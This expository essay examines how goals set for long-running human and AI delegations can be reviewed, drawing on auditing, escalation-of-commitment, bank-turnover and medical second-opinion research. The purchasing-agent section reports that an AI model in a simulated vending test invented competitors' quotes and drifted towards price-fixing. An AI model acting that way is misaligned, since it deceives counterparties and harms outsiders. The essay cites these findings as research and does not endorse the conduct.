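# Independent review and self-review of goals in long-running delegations

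## What a review of a delegated goal has to catch

Delegation means giving someone a task and the authority to carry it out. The principal is the person or body that hands over the task, sets its goal, and can change or withdraw that goal. The agent is whoever takes on the task, which may be an employee, a contractor, a company or an AI system. A school board that hires a builder is a principal, and so is a programmer who leaves an AI model to rewrite a codebase overnight. Reviewing a delegated goal means asking, while the work is under way, whether the principal should want what the agent is working towards.

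Economists have mostly studied failures caused by the agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes the principal-agent problem as one where the agent has motives of its own and may withhold information or act against the principal's intentions. But the principal can also cause a failure by setting a bad goal. An honest, competent agent will then deliver a bad result, and the more competent it is, the more thoroughly it will do so. The principal might notice the mistake by looking at the goal again, which is self-review. Or catching it might require an independent reviewer, someone who did not set the goal and does not depend on the principal or the agent for pay, position or conclusions.

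If a job takes ten minutes, the principal sees a bad result and tries again. Tomašev and colleagues also consider AI tasks that run for days or weeks, and human delegations can run for years. In tasks that long, damage accumulates before anyone checks, and circumstances change after the goal is set.

Long delegations therefore often include re-authorization, which is a decision made on a set date or after a set event about whether to continue, change or stop the task. Designers of AI systems have begun to build it in. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, requires every grant of autonomy to have a "shutdown timer". When the timer runs out, the model stops work until the user confirms a new scope. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a scheme in which a delegation expires after a fixed interval, or earlier if someone revokes it.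 *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has the owner give a long-lived "standing delegation" and the system issue short-lived permissions under it for each cycle of work, fetching the current rules each time.

These mechanisms establish whether the agent still has permission to act. That is useful, but a user can confirm a new scope in a second without considering whether the goal was a good one. OpenAI warns that too many confirmation requests could train users to approve everything.

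### Flawed goals and execution errors

A flawed goal does harm, or fails the principal's wider purposes, even when the agent carries it out exactly as instructed. An execution error is a mistake in carrying out the goal. A reviewer can tell them apart by asking whether the damage would still have occurred if the agent had followed the instruction perfectly. If so, the goal was flawed, and if not, the damage came from execution.

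The terms people use for AI failures often blur the distinction between flawed goals and execution errors. Under "misaligned goals", OpenAI gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". The user's goal was fine and the assistant misread it, so by the test above this is an execution error. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of AI agents damaging files, puts 76 cases in a category called "wrong goal", including an agent that deleted files the user had asked it to archive. Here too, the agent pursued a goal the user hadn't given it. The user's own goal would be flawed if they asked the agent to delete the archive, the agent did so, and they later needed it.

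Because no instruction is complete, it can be unclear whether a mistake lies in the instruction or in the agent's reading of it, as when a manager says "cut costs" and the agent cuts the safety inspections. A reasonable rule is to ask whether a competent agent, knowing what this one knew, should have understood what the manager meant.

An agent will sometimes object to a flawed goal, but there are reasons not to rely on this. Tomašev and colleagues borrow from organization theory the idea of a "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. They argue that safety filters and system instructions set the limits of this zone for current AI systems, so a request that breaks no hard rule goes through. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models of that year on 90 computer tasks that a careful assistant ought to question,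 such as protecting confidential files by giving every user full access to them. On average, the models showed an intention to proceed in 80.8% of cases. Newer models may well object more often. But the defects in these tasks were in the instruction itself or in files on the machine, and a price target that rests on a wrong belief about suppliers gives the agent no such clue. An agent that does object is still supposed to give way, as OpenAI wants its models to push back politely and then respect the user's final decision.

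### The purchasing agent

Suppose a pump manufacturer buys a million valves a year at $10 each. The purchasing director tells an AI agent to cut the unit price by 15% within a year, to $8.50, which would save $1.5 million a year. The agent collects bids, negotiates and places orders. Every quarter the director looks at the results and re-authorizes the task. Halfway through the year the price is down 9%, and the task appears to be on track.

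The case is invented but plausible. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a test from the company Andon Labs in which a single AI agent runs a simulated vending business for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers.

The director's goal could be flawed in at least five ways. One is that the wording may leave out something that matters. The manufacturer wants cheap pumps that work, but the instruction mentions only the price of a part. If a valve that fails in a customer's basement costs $300 to fix, one extra failure per 200 valves cancels the whole $1.50 saving from using cheaper ones. The unit price doesn't include these repairs, so the agent can hit its target while the company loses money.

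A goal may also rest on a false premise. The director chose a 15% price cut because they believed suppliers had high margins. If the real margin is 6%, a $10 valve costs $9.40 to make, and the supplier loses 90 cents on each one it sells at $8.50. It will refuse, go out of business, or cut costs on something the contract doesn't mention. Rewording the goal would not help, because the supplier's margin is too small to cover the cut.

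A goal that was sound when it was set can also become wrong because circumstances change. In January the suppliers had idle machines and would have taken almost any order, but in May a fire closes a large foundry and buyers start bidding against one another for the remaining capacity. Reviewing the original decision won't reveal the problem, because the decision was sound in January. A quarterly re-authorization is better at catching this flaw than the others, provided the reviewer looks at the market and not just at the agent's progress.

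A review also has to catch goals that conflict with the principal's other aims. Suppose an agent finds that it can get a large discount by giving every order to one supplier, but the head of operations has spent years keeping two suppliers in business so that a strike at one does not stop the production line. Cheap parts and secure supply are both sensible aims, so only someone who knows about both can see the conflict, and a big company may have no such person.

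Finally, the goal may harm outsiders. Suppliers might meet the new price by cutting wages or dumping waste, and the manufacturer might profit from it. The agent's own conduct can also cause harm. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Andon Labs found that the AI model Claude Opus 5, running a simulated business for profit, invented competitors' quotes when it bargained with suppliers. It also recognized that fixing prices could break American antitrust law, but later moved towards a similar arrangement. It is arguable how much of this the goal caused. Nobody asked for lies, but a hard target with a weak channel for raising problems leaves room for them. Harm to outsiders differs from the other problems because the principal may not want to find it, so a reviewer who considers only the principal's interests could see it and not object.

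### Four conditions for a catch

For a review to stop any of this, four things have to go right. First, the facts that reveal the flaw must reach the reviewer. Someone who gets only the quarterly price report will never learn about the flooded basements. Second, the reviewer must not share the principal's mistake. A consultant with thirty years in the same trade may believe in high margins as firmly as the director does, and approve the cost sheets. Third, the reviewer must report the flaw clearly enough that the principal can't mistake it for a quibble. Fourth, the principal must act on the report by changing the goal or stopping the work.

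The middle of this chain comes from accounting. Linda DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined audit quality as the market's assessment of the joint probability that an auditor will both "discover a breach in the client's accounting system" and "report the breach". Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng (2021), in *Measuring Audit Quality*, count this among the two most cited definitions in their field. *A Framework for Audit Quality* (2014) interprets the two halves as skill and independence, which are separate qualities. DeAngelo argued that big audit firms give better audits because they have more clients to lose if a cover-up comes out. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, objected that the link between having more to lose and discovering a breach was very vague. The objection seems right, because the fear of losing clients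 gives an auditor a good reason to report a breach but does much less to explain how the auditor finds one.

Auditors sometimes gather too little evidence or lack independence from the client. Rajgopal and colleagues reviewed 141 enforcement releases from the American securities regulator and 153 class-action lawsuits, and found that 200 of the cases alleged the first failure and 122 the second. These are allegations, mostly settled out of court, about audits that had already been picked out as bad, so they do not show how often ordinary audits fail.

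Reviewing a goal needs the two extra conditions because the reviewer lacks two things an auditor has. First, an auditor checks the accounts against rules the client did not write, which gives some protection against adopting the client's view. There is no such rulebook for what a valve should cost. Second, an auditor's report also reaches investors and lenders, who can sell their shares or refuse a loan whatever the managers think. The reviewer of a goal usually reports to the person who set it.

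The chance of a catch is then a product of four probabilities:

P(catch) = P(see) × P(not share) × P(report) × P(heed)

Each term assumes that the earlier steps went well. If, for illustration, the first three terms are 0.9 and the principal heeds only one warning in five, the product is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 0.15. The review then catches roughly one flawed goal in seven, even with an excellent reviewer. A reviewer who was perfect on the first three terms would raise the figure only to 0.20, because the product can't exceed its smallest term. With the original reviewer, it would rise to 0.29 if the principal heeded warnings twice as often.

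The same arithmetic shows why it isn't obvious whether to bring in an outsider. The values in this table are invented too.

| Who reviews | See | Not share | Report | Heed | Catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The director | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.16 |
| An outsider | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.18 |

The director knows the company and has no trouble reporting to themselves, but they originally believed in the goal and probably still do. The outsider is more than three times as likely to be free of the mistake, yet the total barely changes. Lost context offsets some of the gain, because the outsider lacks some of the reasons, history, constraints and other aims needed to judge the goal. Deference, when the reviewer softens an objection because the principal disagrees, or capture, when the reviewer drifts towards serving the people under review, offsets more of it. The second column is also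 a guess, because an outsider may be prone to the same mistakes as the principal (correlated error). Different numbers could clearly favor either side, so the argument has to be about what the numbers are.

The formula has two limits. Its terms affect one another, so a reviewer whose last three warnings had no effect may not write a fourth. It also counts only catches and leaves out false alarms, which are objections to sound goals. A reviewer who objected to every goal would score well on the first three terms but raise so many false alarms that the principal would soon stop reading the objections.

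### What the evidence is about

Most of the available evidence concerns execution errors or judgments of fact, and very little concerns goals. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 4,367 that described a failure of delegation. They sorted the failures into 23 kinds, such as overstepping the authority the user gave, misreporting what the agent did, and using up resources without making progress. All 23 measure the agent's conduct against the user's expectations, so they would not include a case where an agent flawlessly carried out a foolish instruction. *AgentRx* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed runs, likewise has a category that begins "Goal is correct, but the agent deviates". Another of its categories covers requests that lack information the agent needed, but not whether the user should have wanted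 what they requested.

Anyone can check for an execution error by comparing the result with the instruction. To find a flawed goal, a reviewer has to question the instruction itself. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, who thought that the most severe failures were the hardest to notice. Flawed goals are probably even harder to notice, because the result matches what was requested.

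Findings about second opinions, audits and AI reviewers apply to some flaws in goals better than to others. Whether suppliers earn 6% or 25%, and whether a foundry has burned down, are questions of fact, much like whether a scan shows a tumour or a ledger balances, so results from medicine and auditing should apply fairly well. They should apply less well to failure costs and secure supply, because the reviewer also has to know what the company wants and how much of one thing it would give up for another. They should apply least well to harm to outsiders, because the reviewer and the principal can agree on every fact and still disagree about whose losses count.

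## What principals can catch by reviewing their own goals

The easiest way for the purchasing director to review the 15% target is to ask, after three months, whether it still looks right. How much this helps depends on how well people correct their own mistakes when they look again. Psychologists have studied a simple version of this problem by asking people to guess a number, asking them again later, and comparing both guesses with the true value.

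### Guessing the same thing twice

Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, divide the error in a guess into three parts:

error = shared bias + personal bias + noise

Everyone who guesses has the shared bias. Personal bias differs between people but stays the same from one guess to the next. Noise changes with every guess, even from the same person. Someone who guesses repeatedly and averages the answers removes only the noise. Averaging the guesses of many people also removes the personal biases, because some run high and others run low, but the shared bias remains.

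Suppose valve suppliers earn a 6% margin but the director believes they earn 25%. Of the 19 points of error, ten come from a trade magazine that the whole industry reads, six from the director's early career at an unusually profitable valve maker, and three from whatever came to mind that morning. If the director reconsiders the question on many mornings and averages the answers, the estimate settles at 22%. If the director asks many colleagues in the industry instead, it settles at 16%. At a 16% margin, a $10 valve costs $8.40 to make, so the target price of $8.50 would still look barely possible, and both reviews would approve the goal. To learn that the margin is 6%, someone has to look at a supplier's costs.

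How much a second look helps depends on the sizes of the three parts, and measuring them takes a lot of guesses. Van Dolder and van den Assem got theirs from Holland Casino, a Dutch state-owned chain. In the last seven weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015, every visitor received a code to enter a competition to guess how many small objects filled a transparent container shaped like a champagne glass. The people with the closest guesses shared €100,000. The three competitions drew about 1.2 million guesses, and each year about 60,000 people guessed more than once.

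The average of a person's first two guesses was slightly more accurate than either guess alone. The average of ten guesses from one person was slightly less accurate than the average of one guess each from two people. Even averaging an endless series of guesses from one person would only match averaging one guess each from 1.6 to 2.1 people, or about 1.5 people once the researchers removed the effect of players improving with practice.

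The model explains why there is a ceiling. Write μ for the shared bias, τ² for the variance of personal bias across people, and σ² for the variance of the noise. The expected squared errors are then:

- one person averaging t guesses: μ² + τ² + σ²/t
- T people guessing once each: μ² + (τ² + σ²)/T

As t grows without limit, the first expression falls toward μ² + τ². The second reaches that value when T = 1 + σ²/τ². In the casino data, personal bias varied about twice as much as noise, so T is about 1.5 people.

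The competitions also show how large a shared bias can be. In 2015 the container held 22,186 casino chips, and more than 400,000 guesses averaged 41,278, which was 86% too high. This average is a geometric mean, which is less affected by wildly high guesses. In the two earlier years the crowd had guessed 19% and 32% too low, so a correction based on those years would have made the 2015 estimate worse.

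Waiting helps because people forget their earlier reasoning. The correlation between a player's two guesses was above 0.8 when they were entered at the same moment, and about 0.5 when they were several weeks apart. In the model, an endless series of guesses with correlation ρ is worth 1/ρ people, so the wait raises the value of self-review from at most 1.25 people to about two. The part of the correlation that fades with time halved roughly every eight days, so waiting a week gives less than half of the benefit.

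The players chose when to guess, though, and could talk to friends between guesses, so some second guesses may have been partly someone else's. Experiments avoid this problem but disagree about delay. Vul and Pashler, who reported the effect in *Measuring the crowd within* (2008), asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. Averaging two guesses cut the squared error of the first by about 8% when the second came immediately and by about 18% when it came three weeks later. In *Measuring the crowd within again* (2014), Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues repeated the experiment with 611 students and a preregistered plan, and found cuts of 8% and 10%, a difference well within chance. Delay did help when they compared the average with the second guess, but they hadn't planned that comparison. Waiting probably does some good, since the casino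 data are extensive and show the same pattern in all three years, but it may not double the gain.

In both experiments the second guess was worse than the first, and the improvement came from averaging the two. At re-authorization, however, the principal's latest view normally replaces the earlier one instead of being averaged with it. The director could average a 15% target and a 9% one, but could not average a decision to continue with a decision to stop.

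The casino comparison overstates the value of outsiders in one way, because every player could see the whole container, whereas an outsider knows less about the pump company than the director does. But an outsider can be much less accurate than the director and still be worth asking. If we ignore the bias they share and their errors are unrelated, the average of their estimates has a squared error of (a + b)/4, where a is the director's squared error and b is the outsider's. A simple average therefore improves on the director's estimate whenever b is less than 3a. Van Dolder and van den Assem make an exception for questions that only one person knows enough to answer, such as strictly personal matters. How much the company would pay to keep a second supplier in business may be partly a question of this kind.

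Unlike the casino players, the director also gets new information during a delegation. For example, suppliers refuse to bid, repair bills arrive, or a foundry burns down. New facts can correct even a bias that the whole industry shares, so reviewing a goal should work better than making a second guess about the container, though that depends on how fairly the director interprets those facts.

### Defending an earlier choice

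The director has promised the board $1.5 million and so has a reason to stand by that number, unlike a casino player who guessed 9,000 last week. Psychologists call it escalation of commitment when people put more into a failing course of action because they chose it earlier. The classic experiment on it is Barry Staw's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976).

Staw asked 240 undergraduates to play a financial officer with $10 million to give to one of a company's two divisions. Some made the choice themselves, while others learned that a previous officer had made it. They then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or kept declining, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. The students committed most to a division when they had picked it themselves and it had done badly. Staw attributed this to self-justification, because cutting off the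 money would have meant admitting a mistake. Sleesman and colleagues reviewed more than 160 studies of escalation in a 2012 meta-analysis and found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent more money and time.

Staw's original experiment has not replicated well. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, reran it with 400 American online workers, using the same procedure and materials. The table shows the average amount, in millions of dollars, that participants put into the division chosen earlier, out of $20 million.

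| Results since the first choice | Participant chose the division | Someone else chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 11.49 | 9.02 |
| Bad | 8.41 | 6.99 |

People were moderately more committed to choices they had made themselves. But bad results lowered commitment to their own choices as well as to other people's, and there was no sign that failure made people cling harder to what they had picked. Other attempts to replicate Staw's finding were no more successful. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one by Białek and colleagues in which 365 participants invested more in the more promising projects, and another with mixed results.

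These numbers suggest that people are lenient towards their own choices but still respond to evidence. Participants left $1.4 million more in a failing division if they had picked it, which is a real bias but far short of funding it regardless of results. The bias may come from a lasting preference rather than self-justification. People who choose the consumer division presumably like its prospects, and they may still like them after some poor years. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* lists a preference for the original option as a cause of escalation separate from responsibility for it. In the casino model, a lasting preference is simply personal bias and need not involve any urge to save face.

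According to the same paper, most escalation experiments use hypothetical scenarios, and almost none test responsibility with real stakes. The experiments could easily understate the problem, because an online worker loses nothing by dropping an imaginary division, while a director who drops a target in front of the board may lose a bonus or a promotion.

They also leave out that a flawed goal can produce figures that look good, which makes matters worse. Staw's participants had five years of figures showing that a division was failing. The director's figures show the unit price down 9% halfway through the year, which looks like success, so there is no bad news to explain away. This puts the director in the top left cell of the table, where participants had chosen the course themselves and the results looked good. Commitment was highest in that cell.

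### When somebody else takes over

If people go easy on their own decisions, a successor should judge those decisions more harshly. Banks offer a good test, because they must repeatedly decide whether to lend more to a troubled borrower, and their accounts record what they decided. A bank sets money aside as a provision when it expects to lose money on a loan, and writes the loan off when it no longer expects repayment. Both amount to admitting that the loan was a mistake, or at least that it went wrong.

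Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, followed 132 California banks for nine years and found that turnover among senior executives predicted both loan-loss provisions and write-offs. Provisions and write-offs did not predict turnover, so the banks don't seem to have admitted their losses first and then fired the people responsible. But a board that has already decided to acknowledge bad loans may start by replacing the executives, in which case the new executives deserve less of the credit.

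India's government-controlled banks get around this difficulty because their chief executives must retire at 60, however the bank is doing. Tantri (2024), in *The Role of Bank CEOs In Zombie Lending During A Crisis*, compared 11 of these banks whose chief changed during the 2008 financial crisis with 16 whose chief stayed. The study counted a borrower as weak if its earnings before the crisis didn't cover its interest payments. In any quarter, new chiefs were 1.1 percentage points less likely to make a new loan to a weak borrower, a fall of about 29% that is statistically indistinguishable from zero. There is firmer evidence of a relative shift in lending. After a change of chief, lending shifted from weak borrowers towards healthier ones by 2.4 points, compared with a weak borrower's usual 3.8% chance of getting a loan in a quarter. In the simplest version of the estimate, about two-thirds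 of the shift came from extra loans to healthy firms, so the new chiefs seem to have redirected money more than they cut off borrowers.

Tantri has some evidence against the loss-of-context objection. The objection is that the old chiefs knew the borrowers and might have had good reasons to be patient, while a newcomer might have mistaken a firm that was short of cash for one that was finished. Years later the central bank sent auditors to check how much the banks should have set aside for bad loans. Banks that had kept their old chief through the crisis had understated the amount by more than the others, on average by about 1.5% of the bank's income. Firms that had been weak before the crisis also increased their investment more if they had borrowed from banks with new chiefs, which suggests that the newcomers could pick out the ones worth saving.

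Tantri explains this by incentives. During the crisis, the central bank let banks ease the terms of troubled loans without recording a loss. An old chief could use this to report good profits before retiring, and chiefs with above-average profit growth were about 40 points more likely to get a directorship or regulatory post afterwards. A new chief would still be in office when the loans failed. In normal times, Tantri found no difference between old and new chiefs. Either incentives or self-justification could explain that, since there is less failure to justify in good years. Banks with thin capital offer a better test, because admitting losses there could have threatened the bank and so the new chief's career. New chiefs at these banks were more willing to lend to weak borrowers than new chiefs elsewhere. Self-justification wouldn't explain this difference, since new chiefs had no past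 decisions of their own to defend. The estimate is somewhat shaky, though, and falls just short of significance in the strictest version.

A successor can also overcorrect. *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* (Sarkar, Subramanian and Tantri, 2019), an earlier study of the same group of banks, examined 79 retirements from 2002 onwards. Provisions rose by 8.5% in a new chief's first quarter, and lending fell by 7% during the year of the change. When the new chief first announced results, the bank's shares dropped 1.7% over three days relative to what market movements would predict. The authors argue that a newcomer who can't yet tell which loans are sound cuts back in general to protect their own position. Investors could also have been reacting to losses they hadn't known about, and the extra provisions did predict later bad loans. But earlier research found that share prices usually rise when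 a bank discloses hidden losses, and the fall in lending didn't come from ending loans that merely kept bad borrowers afloat. The new chiefs seem to have caught some real problems but also raised a fair number of false alarms.

New chiefs lent more to healthy firms in one of the two Indian studies and less overall in the other. The results may differ because one study measured the chance of a new loan during a crisis and the other measured total lending across many years. In a working organization outside banking, Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) also found only conditional support for giving later decisions to someone other than the person who made the first one.

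Whether the old chiefs were protecting their pride or their careers matters in practice. A principal can work on their pride without outside help, by being disciplined about how they think. But if the director's bonus depends on the unit price, reflection won't change that incentive, and the director may keep the goal even after recognizing that it is flawed.

### Making self-review work better

The simplest improvement is to wait before looking again. A quarterly review allows more than enough time for the director to forget as the casino players did, provided the director writes down a fresh view before rereading the original plan. But the agent keeps working and spending continues during the wait, and Sleesman and colleagues found that money already spent is associated with more escalation. So a director who waits remembers less of the old reasoning but has more spending to defend. Waiting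 may not be possible on shorter tasks, such as when a programmer has to check an overnight rewrite the next morning. Repeating the review can partly make up for these limits. In the casino data, five guesses made within about half a day were roughly as good as two guesses made more than six days apart.

A principal can also assume that the goal is wrong and work out why. This deliberately aims for the same effect that forgetting has by accident. Van Dolder and van den Assem cite several experiments in which averaging helped more when people based their second estimate on different knowledge or assumptions from the first. The director could suppose that the year ends badly and explain what happened. Asking "am I still confident about margins?" is not enough, because the director would think of the same magazine and the same early career. In January, the director could write, "The suppliers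 were losing money on every valve and started using cheaper seals," and would then have a reason to check the cost sheets.

The instruction probably has to be that pointed. *Deescalation strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several ways of loosening people's attachment to a losing project. One was to have them write out the advantages and disadvantages of each option, and it wasn't among the three that worked best. Someone who likes a goal can list its advantages and disadvantages and still like it. Even a director who sincerely tries to argue the opposite can only use the objections they think of. If everyone in the industry believes in high margins, it may never occur to the director that suppliers are losing money.

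One of the three methods that worked was to set minimum targets in advance, with a commitment to change course if the project missed them. The director might write in January that the agent must stop if valve failures rise by one in 400, the point at which $300 repairs would cancel half of the $1.50 saving. A fair standard is easiest to write in January, because the director has no results to explain away and has not yet told the board about any savings. By May, the director only has to check whether the failure rate has crossed that limit. Setting a minimum target also ensures that someone measures the failure rate.

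Simonson and Staw also had success with making bad outcomes less threatening to the person deciding, and with judging people on how they made a decision instead of how it turned out. Reducing the threat makes sense if the problem is the director's career, and a board could help by agreeing in January that dropping the target will not count against anyone. The evidence for judging people on their process is weaker now. According to FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues failed to reproduce the accountability effects in 2021 with materials as close to the original as they could make them, then ran a second experiment with an even stronger manipulation. The atlas records the outcome as a failure. The replication was about accountability, so it does not count directly against minimum targets, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on a single laboratory comparison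 from 1992.

Minimum targets work best for flaws the director can foresee and measure, such as failed valves, late deliveries or a supplier dropping out. But the director writes them with the same beliefs that produced the goal. A director convinced that suppliers earn 25% has no reason to limit supplier losses, and one who has never thought about the river behind the foundry will not set a limit on dumping. The director can also change the targets later, and in May, with failures at one in 390 and the annual savings nearly achieved, there will be a reasonable-sounding case for doing so.

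## What second opinions in medicine change

The director's safeguards depend on the same beliefs as the goal, so the next thing to try is review by a second person. Medicine has long used this kind of review. Patients take one doctor's conclusion to another, hospitals recheck slides and scans from elsewhere, and some insurers have required a second opinion before an operation.

Published figures for how often the second doctor changes something range from 1% to well over half, but one of the higher figures is misleading. *Patient-initiated second medical consultations* (Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies and reported that differences between opinions had a potential major impact "in up to 58% of cases". The 58% comes from a single lung cancer study and is a share of disagreements, not of patients. The two opinions differed on 91 points, of which 53 could have had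 a major effect on survival, illness or quality of life. A later review, *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* (Jahanzeb, 2026), reports the same result as 28% of 188 patients.

Four other studies set up the comparison in different ways. Farooq, Abdelkader and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the value of second opinion pathology review*, examined every second-opinion pathology case at their institution in 2018. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic compared the referring and final diagnoses of 286 patients whom primary care providers had referred to its general internal medicine division. Lipitz-Snyderman, Chimonas and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical value of second opinions in oncology*, had specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer center, go back over the records of 120 patients who had arrived with a treatment plan from elsewhere. In *Evaluation of Outcomes From a National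 Patient-initiated Second-opinion Program* (2015), Meyer, Singh and Graber studied 6,791 opinions from Best Doctors, a company that provides free second opinions to employees of its client firms. Its physicians summarize the full medical record, identify the unresolved questions and send them to an expert.

| Study | What counted as a change | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Farooq and colleagues | Major disagreement that altered the patient's care | 1% |
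| Mayo Clinic | Distinctly different diagnosis | 21% |
| Lipitz-Snyderman and colleagues | New treatment plan that should leave the patient better off | 35% |
| Meyer and colleagues | Any change in diagnosis or treatment | Over 40% |
| Mayo Clinic | Different or refined diagnosis | Up to 88% |

### Why the rates differ so much

Much of the spread comes from what the researchers counted. The Mayo Clinic's announcement leads with the 88%, but three-quarters of those patients had a refined diagnosis, which may only mean a more exact name for what the first provider already suspected. Farooq and colleagues found major disagreements in another 3.7% of cases that didn't affect the patient's care. A single study can also produce three different rates. *Repeat Breast Ultrasound Demonstrates Utility with Added Cancer Detection* cites one by Whorms and colleagues in which specialists rereading breast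 images disagreed with 16% of the original reports, changed the care of 7% of patients, and found additional cancers in 4%.

The studies also drew on different patients. MPR News' *Second opinions are often sought, but their value isn't clear* reports that 22.5% of the people in the Best Doctors study sought a second opinion because their symptoms hadn't improved. Such patients are more likely than most to have the wrong diagnosis. The evidence is less clear on whether it matters who asks. In *Impact of Second Opinions in Breast Cancer Diagnostics and Treatment*, the second opinion differed from the first about equally often when a doctor asked (42.5%) and when the patient did (45.6%). But Jahanzeb cites a study of 684 prostate cancer patients where the diagnosis changed 41% of the time when a urologist asked and 25% when the patient did.

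Second opinions also tend to differ more from the first when the case is harder. Farooq and colleagues found major disagreement in 15.3% of thyroid needle samples, which contain only a few loose cells, and in 3% of chest samples. Among the French patients Jahanzeb describes, the odds that the two opinions differed were nearly three times as high for complex cases.

The pump company should expect the same pattern. An outsider will object to many of the goals if the director sends only those that already worry somebody, and to few if the director sends them all. The company couldn't judge the outsider's skill from either rate.

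### When two doctors disagree, who is right?

A second opinion can replace a right answer with a wrong one, so a 40% rate of change is not necessarily a 40% rate of caught mistakes. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the first doctor is right 80% of the time, the second is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 26% of cases. In 18% the second doctor corrects a mistake (0.2 × 0.9), and in 8% the second doctor introduces one (0.8 × 0.1). Nearly a third of the disagreements are therefore new errors, even though the second doctor is better. If the two doctors were equally good, half of the disagreements would be new errors. In another 2% of cases both doctors give the same wrong answer, so nobody notices the mistake.

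Most of the studies can't separate these cases. Hardeep Singh, a researcher on the Best Doctors study, said in the Kaiser Health News article republished by MPR News that the team didn't know whether the first diagnosis was correct, or the second, or neither. About 95% of patients were satisfied with the service, but only 61% planned to follow its advice, which suggests they had doubts too. The Mayo Clinic researchers assumed that the final diagnosis was correct. That is reasonable when the second doctor has better tests, but whether the final diagnosis is correct is the question here.

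Lipitz-Snyderman and colleagues used a more careful method, in which two specialists judged each case separately before comparing notes. Neither reviewed their own patients. Their agreement on whether the treatment change mattered was almost perfect, but both worked at the hospital that had given the second opinion, so they may have agreed because they shared its habits. They also judged how a typical patient would probably fare instead of tracking what happened to these patients. They did identify two patients who were worse off. One got what the reviewers considered an inferior chemotherapy plan, and the other had a bleeding tumour and needed a transfusion while waiting for the second opinion.

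Another approach is to check the first opinion against published treatment guidelines, as a German cancer center did for 584 patients. *Improving the Quality of Care for Cancer Patients through Oncological Second Opinions* found that 54.5% of first opinions were compliant and complete, and concluded that the other patients would not have received a guideline-compliant recommendation. That conclusion is too strong, because another 13.2% of first opinions were compliant but incomplete. According to Jahanzeb, only 6.8% were clearly non-compliant.

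Studies can also undercount disagreement, because doctors who defer to a colleague may not report their objections. Jahanzeb describes interviews with 26 Dutch cancer and blood specialists, who avoided reporting minor differences so as not to damage relations with the referring doctor.

### What happens when there is an answer to check against

In breast screening, a biopsy or the following two years will usually show whether a woman had cancer, and therefore which radiologist was right. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, studied 99,013 Dutch mammograms. Two radiologists read each one without seeing the other's verdict, and the program recalled the woman for tests if either found the mammogram suspicious.

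The first readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers added 612 recalls and found 82 more cancers. The other 530 were false alarms, about six and a half for every cancer found, compared with fewer than four for the first readers. The extra recalls were less likely to find cancer because the first readers had already picked out most of the obvious cases.

Another 162 cancers were diagnosed before the next screening round, and six were found because a supervising radiologist followed up the suspicions of the staff who took the images. The second readers therefore caught 82 of the 250 known cancers that the first readers had passed, or about a third. Some of the rest were probably still too small to see. Some of the 82 may have been slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed anyone, since the invasive ones were more often low-grade than those the first readers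 found. Coolen and colleagues add that a radiologist might read differently without a second reader. If the first readers were a little less careful because someone would check their work, the study overstates what the second readers added.

The number of false alarms depends partly on what happens after a disagreement. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, pairs of radiologists discussed the images they disagreed about, which led to 148 extra referrals and 37 extra cancers found, or three false alarms per extra cancer. In discussion, they also dismissed one cancer that the first reader had spotted. These radiologists referred far fewer women to begin with, though, so discussion may not be the only reason there were so few false alarms.

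The results in pathology are less encouraging. In *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues (2019) used 240 biopsies of moles and melanomas, deliberately including a high share of difficult ones. Three experienced pathologists agreed on a reference diagnosis for each biopsy, using five grades of severity. Then 187 other pathologists, working alone, each graded 48 of the biopsies. The researchers simulated second opinions by combining two pathologists' grades, with a third pathologist's grade settling any disagreement.

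A single pathologist chose the wrong grade 47.9% of the time, and second opinions on every case reduced that to 44.8%. The share of grades that were too severe fell by half, from 6.3% to 3.1%, but the share that were too mild stayed at about 42%. Most errors were of this second kind, and second opinions did little to correct them because the pathologists shared the tendency to grade too mildly. The casino guesses showed the same kind of shared bias. The rate at which two verdicts on the same biopsy matched rose from 54.8% to 64.3%, about three times as much as accuracy did, so a hospital that tracked only agreement would have overestimated its improvement.

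It made more difference who gave the second opinion:

| First pathologist | Reviewers | Wrong grade |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist | None | 52.8% |
| Generalist | Generalists | 50.1% |
| Generalist | Skin specialists | 40.7% |
| Skin specialist | None | 40.5% |
| Skin specialist | Skin specialists | 36.7% |

A generalist with specialist reviewers did about as well as one specialist working alone. So most of the gain in that row came from specialist expertise, and the patient could have had it by going to a specialist in the first place.

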